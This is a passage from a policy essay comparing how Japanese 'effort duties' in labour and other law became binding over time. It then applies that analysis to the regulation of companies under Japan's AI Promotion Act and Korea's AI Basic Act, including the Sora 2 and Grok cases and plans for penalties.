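| Equal employment | 1985 | 1997 | 12 | – | Open resistance had faded |
| Retirement at 60, Japan | 1986 | 1994 | 8 | 68% of firms | Most firms already complied |
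| Work to 65 | 1990 | 2004 | 14 | – | Rising pension age |
| Retirement at 60, Korea | 1991 | 2013 | 22 | At most 40% of workplaces with a retirement age | Ageing, and a pension age that began to rise that year |
| Part-time work (partly binding) | 1993 | 2007 | 14 | – | More part-timers, including breadwinners |
| Indoor smoking | 2002 | 2018 | 16 | – | Tokyo Olympics |
| Reasonable accommodation of disability | 2013 | 2021 | 8 | – | Scheduled review |
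| Cybersecurity of critical infrastructure | 2014 | 2025 | 11 | – | National security |

A dash means no comparable figure exists. The intervals run from enactment to enactment, and employers usually had another one to four years before the binding duty took effect.

The famous conversions were slow partly because they were contested. In a footnote, Araki mentions two that attracted much less attention. Employers had to try to give part-timers their terms in writing from 1993, and a general rule replaced that duty in 1998. Firms that used agency workers had to try to hire them directly from 1999, and a 2003 amendment required them to make an offer. Leave to look after a sick child went from an effort duty in 2001 to a right in 2004. Shorter hours or similar help for parents of children aged one and two began as an effort duty in 1991 and became binding in 2001. Adding these four cases lowers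 the median time to conversion to between 11 and 12 years.

### Childcare leave, 1972–1991

Sources give different dates for when childcare leave became binding. Araki gives 1992, Marinaro gives 1999, and a labour ministry survey report, *平成17年度女性雇用管理基本調査* (厚生労働省, 2006), gives 1995. The statute explains most of the difference. The Diet passed the Childcare Leave Act on 8 May 1991, and it took effect on 1 April 1992, according to a history of women's labour policy from the Japan Institute for Labour Policy and Training. Workplaces with 30 or fewer regular staff had only an effort duty until 31 March 1995, so the ministry's date is when the binding duty reached the last employers. Leave to care for other family members became binding in 1999, the year Marinaro gives for childcare leave.

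The effort duty came from a 1972 welfare law for working women. Three years later, the Diet created a separate leave scheme for women in public-sector teaching, nursing and nursery work. Yukiko Senda (仙田, in *企業が女性活用をしない理由（2）*, "Why companies do not make use of women") points out that schools already had a pool of substitute teachers for maternity cover, and a substitute could stay on. Private employers had no such pool, and they kept raising this point for the next fifteen years.

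They also used the duty's poor results as an argument against replacing it, so low compliance can help an effort duty last longer. In 1981 the main business associations told the labour minister that it would be reckless to force every firm to offer leave when so few did. Most members of the ministry's advisory council agreed when the equal employment law was being drafted. Little more than a tenth of firms had childcare leave, so the council wanted officials to spread it through guidance first, and the 1985 law kept the effort duty.

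The deadlock ended in parliament. Four opposition parties had introduced a joint childcare leave bill in 1987 and reintroduced it twice after it lapsed. By 1990 the opposition controlled the upper house, so the bill could pass there, and the ruling Liberal Democratic Party began to draft its own proposals. In June 1990 the employers' association Nikkeiren was still objecting that replacement staff were too hard to find. In December the parties agreed that the government should draft a bill, and five months later both houses passed it unanimously.

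The opposition got only part of what it wanted. Its bill would have paid parents a third of their normal wage, but the Act provided no pay. The Act prohibited dismissal for taking leave but left other forms of retaliation to official guidelines, and it contained no penalty for an employer who refused a request. According to the ministry's handbook, which Senda quotes with some scepticism, a worker did not need the employer's consent and could take leave by not coming to work.

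Even so, employers changed their rules quickly. In Senda's figures for workplaces with 30 or more staff, 19.2% had a childcare leave scheme in 1988, after sixteen years of the effort duty. The share rose to 50.8% by 1993, a year after the Act took effect, and to 94.2% by 2012. The series has no figures between 1988 and 1993, and employers were short of workers for part of that time, so some of the increase may have come before the Act. But a gain of more than 30 points in five years, after about 19 in the previous sixteen, is hard to explain without the Act.

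The Act did much less for women's careers. According to National Fertility Survey figures in a 2010 slide summary of Japan's childcare leave rules, 5.1% of women whose first child was born in 1985–1989 took leave and kept their jobs, compared with 13.8% for births in 2000–2004. Yet the share who kept their jobs, with or without leave, barely changed, from 25.0% to 25.3%. More women in the second group had been working before pregnancy, so the share of working women who stayed on fell slightly, from about 41% to 38%. Many of those who took leave would probably have kept working anyway. But even fewer women might have stayed without the Act, since part-time and temporary work was spreading. Only 0.42% of fathers took leave in 1999, according to figures published by the foreign ministry (外務省).

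### What tips the balance

Effort duties do not become binding at any fixed level of uptake. Araki cites an analysis by Terayama, who found that childcare leave became binding when about 17% of firms had it, and retirement at 60 when about 80% did. (The 68% in the table is a share of all firms, including those with no retirement age.) The retirement case fits Araki's view that Japanese legislators wait until most people can follow a rule before making it binding, but the childcare leave case does not.

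Effort duties become binding most easily where most firms already comply. A binding duty then requires nothing new of those firms and may even help them, because it removes an advantage their slower competitors had. It also matters least in these cases, since most of the change in behavior has already happened. Equal employment followed a variant of this pattern, in which companies had changed their written rules and no longer wanted to defend discrimination in public.

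Legislators may also make a duty binding because voluntary progress has stalled, or because they expect it to. In 1976 the Diet feared that employers would hire fewer disabled people in a period of slow growth. Sick-child leave may be another example. One year after the effort duty of 2001, only 10.3% of the workplaces in Senda's figures offered it, up from 8.2% in 1996. The share rose to 16.9% in 2003 and 34.4% in 2004, before the binding duty took effect in April 2005. Senda credits the conversion to a binding duty with some of that growth. If that is correct, employers were responding to a rule they expected, as Araki says they do, but only once it was close.

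An outside deadline can force a decision whether or not firms are ready. The clearest example is the rising pension age, which set the timetable for extending work to 65. Without that extension, each new cohort would have faced a longer gap with neither wages nor a full pension.

Treaties have had limited effect. Akamatsu doubted that the equal employment law would have passed without the 1985 deadline for ratifying the UN convention, but that deadline produced only an effort duty. The ban came twelve years later, without a treaty deadline.

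The part-time law became binding after the part-time workforce had changed. Marinaro reports that by 2007 there were more part-timers than before, and that more of them were young people or men supporting a family. Lawmakers had tolerated unequal treatment for fourteen years, perhaps because they could think of part-timers as married women earning a second income. Marinaro does not put it so bluntly, but this explanation fits the timing.

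When legislators make an effort duty binding before most firms are ready, they tend to leave out many firms or workers. They exempted small workplaces from childcare leave for three years, let employers choose whom to keep until 65, and protected only one part-timer in a thousand from discrimination. Japan's ban on mandatory retirement before 60 came when most firms already complied, and it had very few exemptions. Korea's version of that ban is the main exception to the pattern. It applied in full to workplaces whose retirement ages had never been close to 60, and gave smaller ones only one extra year.

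### Smoking, disability and cybersecurity

Effort duties outside employment have become binding in much the same ways. Japan's Health Promotion Act of 2002 required managers of restaurants, offices, stations and other public places to try to protect people from second-hand smoke. In 2018, with Tokyo due to host the 2020 Olympics, the Diet replaced this with a binding duty. From April 2020 most indoor public places had to ban smoking outside designated rooms, and a manager who ignored an official order could be fined up to 500,000 yen.

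The games gave the health ministry a deadline it could not have set on its own, but restaurants and members of the ruling party still objected. The ministry had to accept an exemption for small restaurants and bars that were already open, which it estimated covered about 55% of eating places. The exemption is meant to shrink as old restaurants close, so the duty is still becoming binding on a larger share of them.

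A 2013 Japanese statute required public bodies to provide reasonable accommodation to disabled people, but private businesses only had to endeavor to do so. Reasonable accommodation means adjusting a service so that a disabled person can use it, for instance by bringing a ramp or reading a document aloud, as long as the burden is not excessive. Japan passed the statute to prepare for ratifying a UN convention, as it had with its equal employment law, which also gave businesses only a duty to endeavor.

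Unlike the older statutes, this one required the government to review the duty on businesses three years after the law took effect in 2016. Tokyo made accommodation by businesses compulsory under its own ordinance in 2018, so companies in the capital were already subject to the stricter rule when the Diet considered it. The national amendment passed in 2021 and took effect in April 2024, eight years after the original law. That is as fast as any case in the table, and the review clause is a plausible reason because it required the government to reconsider the duty. The binding duty is still mild. Ministers can ask a business for a report and issue advice or recommendations, but they can fine it only for failing to report or for reporting falsely.

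#### From effort to incident reports

Cybersecurity is the closest of these cases to AI, because it concerns technical risks that companies understand better than officials do. Article 6 of the Basic Act on Cybersecurity of 2014 required operators of critical infrastructure, such as power companies and banks, to endeavor to secure their own systems voluntarily and actively and to cooperate with government measures. This duty is abstract, since no inspector could apply a rule that said only that operators must be secure.

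The government therefore could not harden it by changing the verb. It took several smaller steps:

1. Officials wrote policies and guidelines for critical infrastructure, which explained what good security involved and asked operators to share information about attacks.
2. A 2018 amendment created a council for sharing such information. Membership was voluntary, but members accepted duties to keep secrets and to answer requests for information.
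3. The Economic Security Promotion Act of 2022 required designated infrastructure operators to submit plans for important new equipment, so that the government could screen them before installation.
4. In May 2025 the Diet passed a law on active cyber defense. It requires those designated operators to register their important computer systems and to report intrusions. An operator that fails to do so can receive an order to correct this, and can be fined if it disobeys. These provisions were due to take effect by November 2026.

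The trigger came from outside the original duty. The government's National Security Strategy of December 2022 had called for active cyber defense, which lets the state detect and disable attackers' servers but requires it to know what is happening on private networks. The government therefore had a new use for the information, and it is not clear that officials had concluded the effort duty was failing.

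Under the 2025 law, operators still only have to endeavor to be secure, but they must also register and report, which officials can check. In the employment cases, by contrast, the original duty itself became stricter. Duties to register and report are easier to enforce, but they risk producing only formal compliance, because a company can file every report on time and remain easy to attack.

### Duties that stayed soft

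All of these intervals come from duties that became binding, which makes that outcome look more certain than it is. Araki selected his main cases as typical examples of effort duties that later became binding, so they cannot show how often this happens. Finding out would require listing every concrete effort duty enacted in a given period, such as the 1990s, and recording what became of each one. Kouhei Yoshinaga, a lawyer who advises the city of Obu, writes in *努力義務は義務か* (吉永, 2025) ("Is an effort duty a duty?") that such duties seem to be increasing every year in many fields, and that few scholars have examined them.

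Yoshinaga also thinks effort duties are common because they provoke little opposition and seem to raise no constitutional problem, so drafters see them as a way to achieve a lot with little trouble. He worries most about drafters who choose an effort duty because a binding one might be unconstitutional, and gives the hypothetical example of a law requiring citizens to endeavor to love the prime minister. A duty chosen for that reason is unlikely to become binding, because the constitutional objection will remain. But such objections can sometimes be overcome. The labour ministry had the same worry about the disability quota and found a way around it.

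Some effort duties disappear, as the 6% hiring quota for older workers did in 1986. The quota had much the same official tools behind it as duties that later became binding, and nobody reading the statute in 1980 could have distinguished it from them.

Other effort duties have not become binding. Since 1995, employers have had to endeavor to give special consideration to rehiring people who left to raise children, and 31 years later this is still an effort duty. The duty is concrete, and legislators could make it compulsory, but it has never had a deadline or much of a campaign behind it.

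An effort duty can still become binding after decades. From 1991, Japanese employers had to endeavor to offer shorter hours or similar help to parents of children between three and school age. When Senda wrote about it in the mid-2010s, this had been an effort duty for more than twenty years and looked as if it would never become binding. In 2024, 33 years after the duty was introduced, the Diet passed an amendment that requires employers to offer these parents at least two flexible arrangements. The amendment took effect in October 2025.

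Cases like this support Araki's decision to stop calling concrete effort duties "transitional". When he published his longer article in December 2004, the Diet had held over the sick-child leave bill, which became law that same month. His article also treated as unresolved a 2001 duty to try not to reject job applicants because of their age, which the Diet made binding in 2007. He could not have distinguished these two duties from the rehiring duty in advance.

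Knowing the pattern does not help much with prediction. In 2014 Asao, who knew the history in detail, reasonably expected the retirement age to rise to 65 the way it had risen to 60, through subsidies, then an effort duty, then a binding rule. He suggested 2025 as a rough target. Instead, the Diet created an effort duty on work to age 70 in 2020, and by 2025 no law required a retirement age of 65.

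One kind of effort duty is transitional from the start. In 1995 the Diet made family care leave binding from April 1999 and put employers under an effort duty until then. Small workplaces had the same arrangement for childcare leave between 1992 and 1995. In both cases the statute set the conversion date, so employers knew a binding rule was coming.

### Whether rest intervals will be next

The duty on rest between shifts is now a candidate to become binding. In January 2025 an expert group at Japan's labour ministry recommended stronger regulation, with a view to a binding rule and with eleven hours of rest as the basic standard. The Diet enacted the effort duty in 2018, so a binding rule would arrive in 2032 if the change took the median 14 years. That median is drawn only from past duties that became binding, and it is a weak guide to any one case.

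Uptake is well below the level childcare leave had reached when it became binding, but that is a poor argument against a binding rule, because the rule would cost most firms little. Resistance would come from the minority that rely on late shifts and early starts. A bigger obstacle is that the Diet has no deadline for a decision like the one the pension schedule created for work to age 65. If a binding rule does pass soon, the earlier cases suggest that it will contain generous exceptions for the firms that rely on those shifts.

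## Japan's AI Promotion Act and the duty to cooperate

Japan's AI Promotion Act came fully into force in September 2025. By November 2026 the government was planning binding duties and penalties for companies that provide the most capable AI. One reason was that some companies had not cooperated with government inquiries, although the Act obliges them to.

### What Article 7 requires

Article 7 contains both an effort duty and a duty to cooperate. In the government's English text, Japanese Law Translation's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization* (2025), "endeavor" applies to using AI in business, and "must cooperate" applies to national and local government measures to promote AI research and use. Officials can probably count safety requests among those measures, because the Act's basic measures include guidelines on appropriate use and the analysis of harmful cases.

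No article of the Act directly requires a company to assess or limit the risks of its models. Suppose a developer releases a model that helps amateurs write malware. If no official has asked the developer for anything, it has probably not breached the duty to cooperate in Article 7. Ignoring a request from officials to explain its safeguards probably would breach that duty, but nothing in the Act lets officials punish the developer for it.

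Universities and other research institutes have a weaker duty under Article 6, which only requires them to endeavor to cooperate. Article 8 sets the same duty for ordinary citizens. A laboratory that trains models but sells nothing might argue that only this weaker duty applies to it. Few commercial developers could argue this, because Article 7 also covers anyone who intends to develop an AI product.

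The drafters' stated reason for the stronger verb had little to do with safety. In January 2025, Cabinet Office officials argued that the law should explicitly call on companies to cooperate because they connect research with everyday life. The argument appears in *内閣法制局御説明資料*, the officials' notes for the Cabinet Legislation Bureau, which vets government bills. Safety is more prominent in *中間とりまとめ 概要* (2025), the summary of a report that the government's AI Strategy Council and a study group completed the following month. The summary places companies' cooperation with government guidelines under the heading of improving safety.

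English-language summaries both understate and overstate companies' duty under Article 7. The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, writes in *Understanding Japan's AI Promotion Act* that companies need only "endeavor to cooperate", but that is the rule for research institutes. The law firm White & Case writes in *Japan's first AI legislation becomes law* that companies "must also comply with any policies" of national or local government. A duty to cooperate is weaker than a duty to comply, and the articles that White & Case cites tell governments to draw up promotion measures without authorizing them to issue orders. The Forum misstates the text but may be right about its effect, since a court could read the provision as a best-efforts duty, as the Supreme Court did with the rule on paid leave.

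### The tools officials have

Under Article 13, the government writes guidelines in line with international norms, including the principles and code of conduct of the G7's Hiroshima AI Process. The drafters did not intend the guidelines to be binding and noted that existing international norms do not require them to be.

Article 16 is the government's main tool for dealing with a particular company. Under it, the government collects information on AI trends and analyzes cases in which improper development or use of AI has infringed people's rights. It then gives companies guidance, advice and information based on the results, or takes "other necessary measures". The drafting notes mention questionnaires, case studies, public warnings and reviews of existing rules.

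This wording is poorly suited to severe risks because the power to analyze cases applies once someone's rights have been infringed. It does not clearly cover a model that could help a terrorist but has not yet done so. Officials can still send developers a general survey about such models, since they can collect information before anyone has been harmed.

Article 25(2) lets the AI Strategic Headquarters, which is the whole cabinet under the prime minister, ask anyone to cooperate when it considers this particularly necessary. It could use this power to question developers, but the drafters mainly intended it for hearings with outside experts. They pointed to similar clauses in Japan's basic laws on intellectual property and the oceans.

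A review clause requires the government to examine how the Act is working and to take further measures if necessary. The drafters wanted it to cover risks that were not yet visible in 2025. It sets no date for the review, unlike the review clause in the 2013 disability statute.

Officials therefore have only the weaker of the powers that the labour ministry used with employers. They can issue guidelines, guidance and advice, but they cannot demand a report or order a company to draw up a plan. This could also matter in court, because the Tokyo judges in the Showa Shell case pointed to a power to demand reports, and a claimant under the AI Promotion Act would have no such power to cite.

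The Act also contains no express power to publish names. The Future of Privacy Forum describes its enforcement as "name and shame", citing Japanese news reports that the government would probably be able to identify companies that do not comply. The government's translation may have added to the confusion, because the English version of Japanese Law Translation's *Outline of the Act on Promotion of Research and Development* lists "announcement" to companies and citizens, while the Japanese original refers only to providing information.

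Nothing in the AI Promotion Act stops a minister from naming a company at a press conference, and ministers did so in both known cases. Publicity can therefore come first, whereas the 1986 statute on older workers made publication a last resort.

### Guidelines, plans and a code on training data

The cabinet adopted the first AI Basic Plan on 23 December 2025 and was working on a second within seven months. *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (Cabinet Office, 2026) keeps the main aim of making Japan "the most AI-friendly country in the world". But officials had become more worried about risk, and warned that AI agents might find weaknesses in computer systems and carry out attacks by themselves. They also promised to make the Act effective and to review systems and operations under it.

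The guidelines are general. According to *AI法に基づく指針骨子（案）の概要*, the Cabinet Office's summary of the draft outline, companies and research institutes should ensure sufficient safety, be transparent enough to earn trust, and set up internal governance of AI. The labour ministry's 1986 guidelines named specific acts, whereas "ensure sufficient safety" leaves the developer to decide what is sufficient. The summary also mentions future technical evaluations of models by Japan's AI Safety Institute, which could make the standard more precise.

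Under a separate code on training data and intellectual property, a company either follows each principle or states why it does not ("comply or explain"). The Japan Association of New Economy (新経済連盟, 2026), a business group, asked in comments on the draft which article of the Act the code was based on. It also complained that companies could not tell what would count as an adequate explanation.

Japan had adopted the code by the start of September, when Amber V (2026) reported in *Japan adopts new guidelines urging AI companies to disclose training data* that it had met public skepticism because it was not binding. In December, the code was still too new for its uptake to show much. One advantage of comply or explain over a bare effort duty is that outsiders can see who has declined to follow a principle. But if any explanation is accepted, it also encourages companies to comply in form only.

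### OpenAI and Sora 2

On 6 October 2025, the Cabinet Office asked OpenAI to prevent copyright infringement through its video generator, Sora 2, which people were using to make anime videos. Minoru Kiuchi, the minister for intellectual property strategy, announced the request four days later (Tuoi Tre News, *Japan urges OpenAI to address copyright issues*, 2025).

According to Comics Beat, the lawmaker Akihisa Shiozaki wanted the government to use Article 16 to have OpenAI explain Sora 2's basic specifications, its filters and its record of deleting material on request. The Act allowed officials to ask for such an explanation. But heise online's *Japan admonishes OpenAI for copyright infringement in AI-generated anime videos* notes that they had no legal means of forcing OpenAI to act.

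On 3 October, three days before the government's request, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that rights holders would get more control over how people used their characters. The request therefore cannot have caused that policy change. Pressure from rights holders is a more likely cause, since the new controls were for them. heise online found no public reply from OpenAI to the request.

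OpenAI also had a reason unrelated to the Act to stay on good terms with Japanese officials. On 2 October it had announced a partnership with Japan's Digital Agency, which was making an AI tool based on OpenAI's technology available to government employees (OpenAI, 2025). A government that is also a customer has some influence even without legal powers. There is no sign that Japan used this influence over Sora 2, but its effect would be hard to separate from that of a duty to cooperate.

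### X and Grok

The second case concerned Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI offers on the social network X. Users had used it to turn photographs of real people into sexual images without their consent. On 16 January 2026 Kimi Onoda, the minister responsible for AI strategy, disclosed that the Cabinet Office had asked X to make immediate improvements.

The request does not seem to have been formal guidance under Article 16. Bernama, the Malaysian news agency, reported that the government might issue guidance based on the AI law if nothing improved. Onoda said that X had not yet responded and that the government would consider every option, including legal measures (Reuters, *Japan probing Musk's Grok AI service over inappropriate images*, 2026).

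X was under much stronger pressure elsewhere. Malaysia, Indonesia and the Philippines had already restricted access to Grok, according to Invezz's *X faces fresh Japan scrutiny as Grok deepfake concerns spread worldwide* (2026), and other governments were investigating. X had also restricted some image editing before Japan's request, although officials thought the risk remained. The request therefore cannot explain those first limits on image editing, and it would be hard to give it much credit for any later ones, since X risked losing whole national markets.

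Both requests concerned harm that had already happened to identifiable people, which is the situation Article 16 describes. They don't show what a developer would do if Japanese officials asked about a dangerous capability that nobody had yet misused.

### Cooperation on frontier safety

The most direct evidence on the duty to cooperate is a single sentence by a Cabinet Office working group on changes to the law, which released the outline of its report on 18 November 2026. 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直しの骨子案、罰則は報告や命令に従わない場合に限る* (2026), from a Japanese news site, quotes a passage about past government inquiries under Article 16. In some cases, the working group wrote, it "could not obtain cooperation" from certain companies.

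This shows that some companies ignored the duty, but not how common that was. The working group did not identify the companies or the inquiries, so the inquiries may not have concerned frontier safety or involved OpenAI or X. The group was also arguing for stronger powers at the time, so it had more reason to mention refusals than to count the companies that had answered.

Members of the group had made a more balanced assessment at their first meeting, on 28 October. The minutes do not name the speakers. According to 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討* (2026), one member thought that voluntary information-gathering worked in some areas but not in others, and that it might be time to make some disclosure compulsory. Someone also asked whether officials could request a report under Article 16 when there was only a risk of harm.

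The work of Japan's AI Safety Institute is weak evidence that developers cooperate. According to the working group's outline, the institute evaluates the safety of AI models, but anyone can test a model that is on public sale. Cooperation would mean giving the institute something it could not otherwise get, such as early access to a model or the results of internal tests.

Developers cooperated when the government was deciding how to regulate them. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all gave evidence to the working group on 11 November, as did the Japanese companies NTT, Sakana AI and SB Intuitions. But they had an obvious interest in shaping the rules, so their participation is little indication of how they would respond to a request for information that might embarrass them.

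### The argument over light regulation

The government originally argued that Japanese companies were falling behind foreign competitors in developing and using AI, and that many citizens distrusted it. Criminal law and sector rules already covered many harms, and the AI Strategy Council favored combining them with guidelines. The Future of Privacy Forum also cites the "agile governance" argument, popular among Japanese officials, that detailed rules for a fast-moving technology soon become obsolete and hinder innovation.

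The drafting notes use a 2024 opinion poll to link safety with growth. About 80% of people who had used AI were more hopeful than anxious about its spread, while about 70% of those who had not used it were more anxious than hopeful. The drafters concluded that Japan had to ease public anxiety to increase the use of AI. The poll does not establish this, because hopeful people are more likely to try AI in the first place. If distrust is the obstacle, that is also an argument for rules with penalties, which might reassure people more than guidelines do.

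Anthropic, which stronger rules would cover, is among the critics of the light approach. Its Japanese branch told the working group that voluntary efforts by developers were "insufficient". It supported binding rules for developers of the most advanced models, including reports of serious incidents and a risk report every six months. It also wanted governments to accept the same evaluation and report across countries, which would make compliance cheaper for a company that already reports elsewhere.

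Google urged the government to avoid a rigid approach and not to impose duties that companies would have to meet before releasing a model. If Japan did require incident reports, Google wanted them limited to cases such as those that had caused serious damage in Japan. This limit would remove much of the reports' value as an early warning. Google also thought safety standards should apply to every provider, regardless of size or nationality.

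SB Intuitions argued that if rules did not reach providers and servers abroad, the burden would fall on companies that took precautions in Japan. Members of the working group had the same concern. The objection also applies to the present Act, since a domestic company that depends on good relations with ministries may feel bound to cooperate while a foreign competitor does not.

Other members thought that companies would hold back if they could not tell whether a rule applied to them, and that an AI statute should not take over problems that privacy law or sector rules could handle. These are good arguments for a narrow rule with a clear threshold, but less persuasive ones for the existing duty to cooperate, which applies to almost every company that uses AI and does not specify what any of them must do.

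### The plan for binding duties

The working group first met at the end of October 2026, saw a first draft of the plan two weeks later and released its outline a week after that. *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (Jiji Press, 2026) reports that a government panel presented the main points of a bill on 27 November. By then Shiozaki, who had wanted to use Article 16 against Sora 2, was a state minister at the Cabinet Office and spoke for the review.

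The working group wanted to leave most AI under existing laws and guidelines. Binding duties would apply only to providers of models capable enough to play a central part in a cyberattack, in terrorism with chemical, biological or nuclear materials, or in serious disruption caused by the AI's own unexpected behavior. Foreign companies would be covered if enough people in Japan used their services. The Kyodo news agency's account of the bill, as relayed in Chinese in *日本拟修改人工智能法* (2026), emphasized the danger of losing control of an AI system.

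| Official tool | Strongest older labour statutes | AI Promotion Act | Outline of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidelines, guidance and advice | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Power to demand reports | Yes | No | Yes |
| Formal recommendation | Yes | Not mentioned | Yes |
| Order | To draw up a plan | No | To take safety measures |
| Publication of names | Yes | No express power | Not listed |
| Penalty | No | No | For failing to report or obey |

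Under the plan, a provider would have a duty to take safety measures, but officials could not fine it simply for failing to do so. They would first have to tell it to report or fix the problem, and could penalize it only if it did not comply. In effect, the plan would make the duty to cooperate binding for a small group of companies. A developer with poor safeguards could still avoid punishment by answering every request and correcting whatever officials noticed, so the plan's effect would depend on how much they could notice.

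The outline contained no amounts. *Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the bill would allow on-site inspections, fines of up to 100 million yen (about $628,000) and prison terms of up to a year. That fine is small for a frontier developer, so the inspections and the risk to individual managers would probably matter more.

The working group also had not decided how capable a model must be for the duties to apply. Its papers compared the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ computing operations used in training with California's threshold of 10²⁶. One member warned that developers would need less and less computing power to reach the same ability, so the government would also have to measure what models can do.

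At the end of November, the government still had to finish the bill and submit it to the Diet. If the Diet passes it in 2027, the change will have taken about two years, much less than for most of the older duties. The working group's reasons for acting included growing fears since the start of 2026 of AI-assisted attacks and unexpected AI behavior, the laws already in force in the EU and California, and the companies that had not cooperated. The foreign laws probably also make the change easier, because the largest developers already have to meet similar requirements under them and the working group wants Japan's rules to match.

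## Korea's AI Basic Act and the duty to attempt impact assessments

Korea's AI Basic Act gives companies one effort duty and several binding ones, a combination Japan is now planning. This should eventually make it possible to compare how the same companies respond to each kind of duty. So far the comparison shows little, because the government has put off most enforcement until at least January 2027 and its guidelines leave very few AI systems under the effort duty.

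### One effort duty among binding ones

The wording below follows the translation in Park's article, except for Article 36. The last column draws on Shin & Kim's *National Assembly passes the AI Basic Act* (2024).

| Article | What the company has to do | Wording | If it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 | Tell users in advance that a product runs on generative or high-impact AI, and label AI output | "Shall notify", "shall indicate" | Fine for a missing notice; for a missing label, an order and then a fine |
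| 32 | Find, assess and reduce the risks of systems above a compute threshold, and report to the ministry | "Shall implement" | Order, then a fine |
| 33 | Check before launch whether its AI is high-impact | "Shall review" | No fine of its own |
| 34 | For high-impact AI, manage risks, explain results, protect users, provide human oversight and keep records | "Shall implement" | Order, then a fine |
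| 35 | For high-impact AI, assess the effect on fundamental rights | "Shall endeavor to assess" | No order or fine |
| 36 | If foreign and large enough, appoint a local representative | Must designate | Fine |

Choi's *Analyzing South Korea's Framework Act on the Development of AI* lists only three violations that can lead to a fine: failing to give users advance notice, failing to appoint a representative, and disobeying an order. The law firm Cooley (2026) adds refusing an inspection. For the remaining binding duties, the Ministry of Science and ICT must investigate and issue an order before it can fine anyone. Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act* lists the duties whose breach the ministry can investigate, and Article 35 is not among them.

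The article headings reflect the difference. In the English version from the Korea Legislation Research Institute (2026), the headings of Articles 31 and 32 contain the word "Obligation" and that of Article 34 contains "Responsibilities", while Article 35 is headed only "Impact assessment".

Some English summaries lose this distinction. Choi, who heads the Korean Association for Artificial Intelligence and Law, writes that the Act includes "an obligation to evaluate" effects on rights. This may be a loose translation of *noryeok uimu*, in which *uimu* means obligation, but a foreign compliance officer would take it for a binding duty. The International Trade Administration, a US government agency, writes that the law "requires businesses to implement AI risk assessment". That is true of Article 32 but not of Article 35, and the summary does not specify which article it is describing.

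The penalties for breaching the binding duties are not very severe either. The largest fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000. That is 0.003% of revenue for a foreign company earning 1 trillion won a year, roughly the level at which it needs a local representative. Under the EU's AI Act, fines can reach 7% of global revenue. A bigger threat is that, according to Cooley, the ministry can suspend a service that endangers safety.

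Article 34 is also partly advisory. Companies must take the measures it lists, but the minister publishes the details and "may recommend" that companies follow them. A company with its own risk plan could therefore argue that it had met the binding part and declined only the advice.

### Who assesses the effect on whom

The ministry published its guideline on impact assessments on 22 January 2026, the day the Act took effect. According to Eichen's *A Window into South Korea's AI Basic Act*, a company should identify the people and groups its system affects, work out which constitutional rights are at stake, judge how widespread and severe the effects could be, and record what it will do about them. A company that already has a comparable assessment, made for the EU's AI Act or under the international standard ISO/IEC 42001, can reuse it, so the extra cost should be small.

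Under Article 35, an assessment must also take account of groups that are especially vulnerable to AI. This part is worded as mandatory, although the company only has to endeavor to carry out the assessment.

Park uses the example of hiring software to show whom the Act protects. One company develops the software, another resells it, and an employer uses it to accept or reject a job applicant. Under the EU's AI Act, the developer and the employer both have duties to protect the applicant. Under the Korean ministry's reading of its Act, the developer and the reseller have the duties, and the "user" they must protect is the employer. The applicant is only an "affected person". Park points out that the impact assessment is the Act's only rule for protecting affected persons, but that rule carries no penalty.

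The ministry's guidelines recommend that companies also consider affected persons when they plan how to protect users. Park argues that some of this advice has no basis in the statute.

Park also thinks that the assessment falls on the wrong company. A reseller never meets the applicants and does not know how each employer will use the software, so it has to guess the likely uses and assess those. The EU gives the task to the organisation that uses the system. The objection is persuasive for resellers but less so for developers, who can change a product before anyone uses it, while an employer usually has to accept the software as supplied. Park also has a stake in the debate, having chaired the group whose draft became the prototype for a presidential council's list of amendments to the Act.

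### Priority in government purchasing

The Act offers one reward for conducting an impact assessment under Article 35. A public body that intends to use a product with high-impact AI "shall give priority consideration" to products that have undergone an assessment. The Future of Privacy Forum calls this use of public purchasing "relatively novel".

Suppose a city wants software that automatically decides who qualifies for a housing benefit. Two companies offer similar products, but only one has assessed how its product might affect applicants' rights. The city has to consider that company's product first. If enough sales depend on this, other suppliers will start doing assessments too, and some may use them to improve products they also sell to private customers. The binding part of the rule applies to the public body, but it gives companies a commercial reason to attempt an assessment.

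Shin & Kim noticed the incentive within days of the Act's passage and advised clients hoping to benefit from it to prepare for assessments. But a company that sells only to private employers or banks gains nothing from it. Article 35 also does not specify how much weight "priority consideration" carries, so a cheaper product without an assessment might still win.

The reward also depends on having done an assessment, regardless of what it found. A supplier that discovered and fixed serious risks would get the same priority as one that did a cursory assessment. Japan's labour ministry paid employers bonuses based on their share of older workers, which officials could count, whereas Korea rewards suppliers for producing a document. Suppliers are therefore likely to comply only formally unless purchasing officials read and compare the assessments.

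Since 21 July 2026, public bodies have had to give priority review to AI products and services more generally, as the newspaper Edaily reported in *AI기본법 시행 반년* (2026). The lawyer Lee Kwang-wook (이, 2026) notes in *우리 회사 'AI 지도' 그려야* that the amendment also created a scheme for officially confirming AI products for public procurement, separate from the check on whether a system is high-impact. A supplier may now be able to get favorable treatment without assessing its product's impact on people's rights, which would weaken the older incentive to do so.

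The other change should strengthen it. From 28 February 2027, a separate statute on AI in public administration will require public bodies that use AI to carry out their own impact assessments. They will need information from their suppliers, and a supplier that already has an assessment will probably be easier to buy from.

That statute is dated February 2026, about thirteen months after the AI Basic Act became law. Korea's effort duty on retirement took 22 years to become binding. The new rule is only a partial hardening, because it binds the public bodies that use AI but leaves the companies that sell it with the same effort duty.

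### What the decree and guidelines changed

The ministry released a draft enforcement decree in September 2025 and issued the final version on 21 January 2026, one day before the Act took effect. Most of the guidelines followed a day later. Companies therefore had almost no time to prepare once the rules were final.

The statute names ten areas in which AI can be high-impact, from drinking water to school exams, and lets the government add others. Under the guidelines, a system must also pass a second test of how serious its effects could be. In *'고영향 AI'라는 낯선 이름*, the lawyer Lee Geun-woo (이, 2026) compares two hiring tools. One corrects typing errors in applications, and the other scores and ranks applicants. The second tool in effect decides who is rejected, so it is much more likely to count as high-impact.

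According to Eichen, a system is generally not high-impact if a person with proper authority really examines its output and makes the final decision. Lee Geun-woo warns that a manager simply copying the AI's ranking would not be enough, and that a screen with only an "approve" button could count as evidence against the company.

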